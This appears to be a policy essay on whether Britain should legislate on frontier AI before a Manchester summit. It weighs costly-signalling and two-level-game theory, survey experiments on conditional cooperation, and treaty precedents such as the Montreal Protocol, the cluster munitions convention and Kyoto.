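If Britain ratified the convention by relying on existing law, it would keep a promise, bring the convention closer to taking effect and accept outside scrutiny of how British public bodies use AI. This would be worthwhile, and ministers could probably do it before the Manchester summit. But if they declared that other appropriate measures were enough for private companies, ratification might make no difference to frontier developers.

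A new Act that applied the convention's principles and obligations to companies would be much stronger evidence, because ministers would have to defend it against businesses that disliked it. The bill the human rights committee wants would go further than the convention in places, for example by requiring prior approval for high-risk systems. Other parts are closer to the treaty. Rijo reported that organisations would have to disclose when they used AI that significantly affected people and explain what they used it for. The charities that wrote to Burnham in November also asked for ratification alongside a bill.

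That Act could implement the convention faithfully without requiring developers to report an escaped agent or share an unreleased model with AISI, both of which Burnham wants from the Manchester Compact. The convention allows states to go further than it requires, so Parliament could add both duties to the Act.

Ratifying would also give Britain a say in how the convention develops. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific AI issues, and the Conference of the Parties can consider additions, which might one day include rules for frontier models. Only states that have ratified will be members of the Conference. They must agree its procedures by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect, and they will also decide what governments have to report. If Britain has not ratified by then, it will have no vote on those decisions.

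## Whether states need rules at home to write rules for others

States often help to write international rules before adopting them at home. Britain helped to write a treaty on cluster bombs and then passed the law it needed. The United States helped to write one on greenhouse gases but never joined it. Passing a law first can reassure other governments that a state will deliver, but the effect depends on how much the state gives up by passing it and how easily it could pass one later.

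### Two ways to make a promise believable

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two costly signals that leaders can use to convince other governments. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or legislators at home will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying for something upfront, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

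Fearon's model is about threats between states. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the same distinction to international institutions, which are closer to the Manchester Compact. A frontier AI Act would combine both kinds of signal. Ministers would use up parliamentary time and American goodwill to pass it, and could not get either back. They would also tie their hands a little, because repealing a safety law would be a public retreat.

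Labour's 2024 manifesto pledge exposed the party to criticism if it broke its word, but committed few resources up front. The government then failed to introduce the bill, and so far it has faced some critical committee reports and a few awkward debates. Other governments can reasonably conclude that breaking a British promise on AI has few political consequences. If Burnham promised in Manchester to legislate later, they would have more reason to doubt him than if Labour had never made the first promise.

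*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed payments that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs are payments a state makes now but can offset if it keeps its word. Britain's spending on AISI is partly an installment cost, because the institute needs money every year. Setting up a frontier AI regulator before the Compact would be closer to a reducible cost, because the regulator's staff would have little to do unless Britain later made the rules.

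Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and incurred a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the four kinds, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, while a high cost made it much more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low. A threat of war is very different from a promise to regulate AI, but if the same pattern holds, a weak Act might persuade other governments no more than a speech would.

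Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports an experiment in which both of Fearon's signals affected how members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, judged a country's resolve. But how credible they found the signals depended on their own outlook on foreign policy. The same British Act might therefore impress politicians in Ottawa but not in Washington.

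### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to any state. Passing a domestic law is a burden of 6 for a sincere state and 14 for an insincere one, while making a speech is a burden of 1 for either. The law is a greater burden for the insincere state because it wants to shield its developers from the rules, so enforcing them is itself a loss. The sincere state wants the rules anyway, so its only burden is the work of passing them.

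| Choice | Sincere state | Insincere state |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law and be believed | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Give a speech and be believed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If other governments believed speeches, both states would give one and gain 9. The other governments would soon notice that insincere states give speeches too, and stop believing speeches. Giving one would then leave a state 1 worse off. The law remains good evidence because passing it would leave an insincere state 4 worse off, even if everyone believed the state. This works only while the value of being believed lies between the law's burden on a sincere state, here 6, and its burden on an insincere one, here 14.

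A law that places little burden on either state fails this test. If the burden were 2 for the sincere state and 5 for the insincere state, both would gain by passing the law, and nobody could tell them apart.

The test can also fail because a country has few developers. Suppose that of the 14 the insincere state loses by passing the law, 6 comes from the trouble of passing it and 8 from restraining its own companies. With hardly any companies to restrain, the 8 might shrink to 1. The insincere state would then lose only 7, and passing the law would bring it a net gain of 3. Britain is closer to this case than the United States is, so a British Act would be weaker evidence of Britain's willingness to make sacrifices than an American Act would be of America's.

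Ministers worry about a different loss, that of access to American models, which a sincere government would also suffer. If that risk added 5 to each government's losses from legislating, the sincere one would lose 11 to gain something worth 10, and the insincere one would lose 12. Neither would legislate, so observers could not tell from the absence of a law whether a government was sincere.

Even without that risk, sincere governments might avoid legislating early. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states generally avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. A government might similarly fear being stuck with the wrong AI rule.

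If few sincere states legislate early, the lack of a law is only weak evidence that a state is insincere. In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere states, if 20 of the sincere states and 5 of the insincere ones legislated early, sincere states would make up 80% of the 25 with a law and 46% of the 175 without one. Other governments that had given a state an even chance of being sincere would then raise their estimate by 30 percentage points if it legislated, but lower it by only four if it did not. On these figures, Britain's broken promise would probably damage its credibility more than the missing law would.

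### How a law changes the bargaining

A law can also strengthen a negotiator who is already believed, by limiting what they can concede. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

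Schelling thought a government could gain an advantage in negotiations if its legislature fixed its position by law, provided that other countries could see this and the legislature could not change the law in time. A British government with a large majority would find it hard to claim that an AI law prevented it from compromising, because it could ask Parliament to amend that law.

Most safety laws also set a minimum, which leaves negotiators free to accept something weaker abroad. If a British Act required incident reports within 72 hours and the G20 preferred two weeks, Britain could sign the G20 text and keep its own deadline. The Act would constrain British negotiators much more if it banned the sale of models from countries without equivalent rules. Such a ban might give Britain some leverage, but it could cause the talks to fail. Schelling warned that a position fixed too firmly may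 go beyond what the other side can concede.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one and with their own parties, legislators and interest groups at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a leader could get approved at home. A large win-set makes an agreement more likely because it is more likely to overlap with the other side's, though a small one can strengthen a leader's bargaining position. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

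Putnam also distinguished between leaders who choose to break a promise and leaders who can't get it approved, and added that an unwilling negotiator may claim to be unable. Other countries have less reason to fear that a British government will be unable to keep its promise than that an American one will, because a prime minister with a Commons majority can usually pass a bill and an American president often can't. They have more reason to wonder whether British ministers want to pass one.

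Putnam's main example supports Burnham's plan to agree principles abroad first. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. President Jimmy Carter, whose energy programme was stuck in Congress, promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan acted first. Carter decided in April 1979 to phase out the controls, although prices did not reach world levels until October 1981. The governments eventually kept almost all the promises they made at Bonn.

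In each country, a powerful minority in government already wanted the policy, and the summit helped that minority win the argument at home. The Manchester Compact could do the same for British ministers who want a frontier AI law, if there are enough of them. But the promises made at Bonn included figures and, in Carter's case, a date. Burnham's four guardrails would need similar detail before anyone could use them to overcome opposition in Cabinet.

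Researchers who study how international agreements form distinguish three kinds of leadership. Structural leadership means using power, such as control of a large market, to influence other countries. Entrepreneurial leadership means brokering deals, and intellectual leadership means supplying ideas that others adopt. An AI Act could add to Britain's structural and intellectual leadership, but it would do little for the brokering that Burnham has emphasised.

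### Experiments on following another country's lead

Several researchers have tested whether action in one country makes people elsewhere more willing to act. Their experiments measure public opinion on climate change, so they are only indirect evidence of how governments would respond to a British AI law.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked 708 American adults how the United States should change its fossil fuel consumption in response to what most other countries did. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 when other countries kept consumption the same, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. The score did not fall when other countries increased their consumption.

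About 55% of participants gave the same answer in every scenario, whatever other countries did, while 23% consistently wanted to do more when other countries did more. The participants came from an online service whose users lean Democratic, and each saw all five scenarios, which may have encouraged some to vary their answers. The results fit the idea that some people become supporters when other countries set a good example, but do not necessarily withdraw their support when others set a bad one.

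Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, avoided the second problem by randomly assigning 6,000 people in France, Germany and the UK to different versions of a question about a carbon tax. Support was 53% when their own country would act alone and 59% when other major economies would introduce a tax too. Among participants who also read that most experts thought the policy would avoid most of the damage from climate change, support was 57% for acting alone and 62% for acting with others. Among those who read that it would avoid only a little of the damage, action by other countries made almost no difference (55% alone and 54% with others). If AI is similar, a British law that people thought ineffective would win little support abroad.

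The experiment most relevant to Burnham's plan compared firm promises with conditional ones. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of ten countries, including the UK, the United States and China. They first asked participants how much their own country should cut its emissions, then told them what another country had supposedly pledged, either firmly or partly depending on what others did. They had to leave the German answers out of this part because of a mistake in the survey.

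Among participants who had said 30%, a firm foreign pledge of 40% slightly raised the cut they wanted at home. A firm pledge of 30%, with another 10% if others agreed, did not raise it. A pledge of 20%, with another 10% if others agreed, lowered it compared with a firm pledge of 30%. Participants seemed to give little credit for the conditional part.

Britain's current position on AI resembles a conditional pledge, because ministers want common principles before they legislate. Such a condition may be more popular at home than abroad. In a separate test, Aklin and colleagues found that people liked their own country's more ambitious pledges better, by about five percentage points, when the last part depended on other countries. Voters may reasonably want to avoid an unfair burden, but the condition does not seem to inspire people abroad.

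Other studies link climate action abroad to support for climate policy at home. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) found in experiments in China and the United States that support rose when people learned that other countries were cutting emissions. *They reduce, we reduce*, a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, found more support among those who thought other countries were making an effort. That survey was not an experiment, so people who already favoured climate policy may simply have been more optimistic about other countries.

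The experiments suggest that a firm British law could encourage other countries a little. The effect might be even smaller for AI, because few voters in Brazil or Japan would hear about a British duty to report escaped agents.

### Four tests from treaty history

Governments had real interests at stake in the past negotiations listed in the table. Only the cluster munitions case involved a government that had already restricted at home nearly everything it asked others to give up.

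| Agreement | Rule at home beforehand | Influence on the text | Who took on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 | Strong, but the United States sought much more than its own law required | Eventually every UN member, including the United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Belgium banned them and Norway suspended their use in 2006 | Norway started and led the talks | More than 100 states, but not the United States, Russia or China |
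| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | The United States had no national limit on greenhouse gases | Strong, especially on emissions trading | Industrialised countries that ratified, but not the United States |
| Paris Agreement, 2015, and Glasgow Climate Pact, 2021 | The UK passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 | Hard to separate from the EU's in Paris; Britain chaired in Glasgow | Nearly all states must submit climate plans under the Paris Agreement, but need not meet their targets |

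#### Ozone

The American aerosol ban first led to deadlock. When governments began negotiating over CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, the United States and several allies with similar bans proposed that every country restrict aerosols. The European Community, which had limited its factories' capacity to make CFCs, proposed that every country do the same. Each side was proposing a rule that would require it to change very little. The convention they agreed in 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

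The United States then proposed deep cuts in all uses of CFCs, including refrigeration and foam, going far beyond its own law. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. American regulators issued the rules to implement this in August 1988, eleven months after the United States had signed. Most of the domestic law therefore came after the treaty, even in the case people cite most readily for legislating first.

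The aerosol ban probably still helped, because it showed that manufacturers could give up a major use of CFCs. It also gave American producers, who feared even stricter national rules, a reason to want their foreign competitors to face the same limits. But scientists' 1985 report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica may have mattered more than any law.

A British AI Act would be unlikely to win over industry in this way, because Britain has so few frontier developers. American state laws are more likely to do so. A company that already reports incidents to California might prefer one international standard to a different rule in every state and country.

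#### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. Belgium passed the first national ban in 2006, and Norway suspended their use the same year. UN talks on conventional weapons, which required consensus, then failed to produce a mandate for a treaty. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 governments adopted the convention in Dublin fifteen months later.

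The early restrictions made Norway and Belgium credible. Norway's was only a government decision, which suggests that a country does not always need a statute to lead. Leaving the consensus forum also made a strong text possible, but it meant going without the largest military powers.

Britain, by contrast, still had cluster munitions when the Dublin talks began. During the talks Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced that Britain would give up its remaining stocks. Britain had no ban at home when it and other American allies helped to secure a clause that lets members take part in military operations with countries outside the convention. Parliament passed the Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act in March 2010, and Britain ratified the convention in May, less than two years after Brown's announcement.

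#### Kyoto

The United States greatly influenced the Kyoto Protocol even though its Senate had already objected. In July 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. As Tingley and Tomz recount, it opposed any agreement that did not also commit developing countries to limit their emissions in the same period. In Kyoto that December, American negotiators won support for emissions trading, which lets one country sell another any emissions cuts beyond those it is required to make. They drew on experience at home, where a 1990 Act had created a similar market for the pollution that causes acid rain.

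The protocol did not meet the Senate's condition. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Other countries had accepted American ideas in a treaty that the United States did not join. The European Union, which had been wary of emissions trading, opened a carbon market in 2005.

In Putnam's terms, the agreement fell outside the American win-set, and everyone could have known this beforehand. An earlier American climate law would have been useful evidence of Congress's willingness to act, but other governments could also have judged that willingness from the vote. In Britain, a Commons vote before the Manchester summit in favour of specific commitments could provide some of the same reassurance as an Act, though it would be much easier to reverse.

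#### Britain's Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 is the closest British precedent for legislating first. It required the government to cut emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050 and to set five-year limits along the way, and it created an independent committee to check progress. A year later, the UN summit in Copenhagen failed to agree a binding treaty. The Act may have made British negotiators more credible, but it did not bring the United States and China to an agreement.

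The Paris Agreement later adopted a five-year cycle of national plans, which resembles the British system. But Britain negotiated in Paris as part of the EU, and many other countries also wanted regular reviews. By the time it chaired the Glasgow summit in 2021, Britain had strengthened its target to net zero and almost stopped burning coal for electricity, so it could reasonably ask others to follow. Even so, India and China had the final text changed from phasing out coal power to phasing it down.

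The Act had a clearer effect on other countries' domestic laws. New Zealand, for example, closely followed the British model when it adopted emissions budgets and an independent commission in 2019. By then the Act was eleven years old, and New Zealand could see how the system worked. Other countries would have less than a year to see how a new AI Act worked before the Manchester summit.

### Why the cases can mislead

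These four cases can't show how often legislating first works. They are well known largely because each produced an agreement, and a country that passed a law and then failed to interest anyone else is easy to overlook. A fair test would look at every attempt to negotiate on similar problems, including the failures, and compare the influence of countries with and without laws at home.

Such a test would still have trouble separating cause from effect. Norwegians who wanted to abolish cluster munitions pushed their government both to restrict its own and to lead the negotiations. Because the same public pressure explains both, the restriction itself might have added very little to Norway's leadership. Governments may also legislate early because they expect a treaty, in which case the prospect of the treaty helps cause the law.

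The European Union's attempt to regulate aviation emissions is a counterexample. From 2012, the EU required airlines flying to and from Europe, including foreign ones, to pay for their carbon emissions, even those outside European airspace. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, and in 2016 the UN's aviation agency agreed a weaker global scheme. The European law may have pushed countries to negotiate, but it also provoked retaliation because so much of the cost fell on foreign companies. A British frontier AI Act would have the same problem, since much of its cost would also fall on foreign firms.

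### How AI differs

The cluster munitions convention saves lives even though the United States, Russia and China have not joined, because every member that destroys its stocks removes some of the danger. But an agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies that matter. Norway's method of bringing together willing states could produce a stronger text than the G20 could, but it would protect British voters much less.

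Negotiators on ozone and climate could also count tonnes of gas. The risk that a model will escape human control has no comparable unit, and governments disagree about which tests are informative. This strengthens the case for trying out definitions in national law first, though EU and Californian regulators will probably learn which definitions work before UK regulators do.

Secrecy also makes promises harder to check. Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses an unreleased model, whereas they can measure CFCs in the atmosphere and spot a coal plant in satellite images. Other governments therefore have to rely more on each state's power to inspect its own developers, and Britain has not yet created that power for frontier safety.

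### What other governments have said

A foreign government citing the missing law as a reason to distrust Britain would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. It is unclear whether any government negotiating on AI has publicly done so. The US government has publicly objected to what an agreement might contain, not to the state of British law.

Public statements would not fully show whether other governments doubt Britain's credibility on AI rules. Diplomats who have to work with Britain's G20 presidency throughout 2027 have good reason to raise such doubts privately, and many G20 members have no frontier AI law themselves. The European Union is in a stronger position to complain because it already enforces duties on frontier developers that Britain has only discussed.
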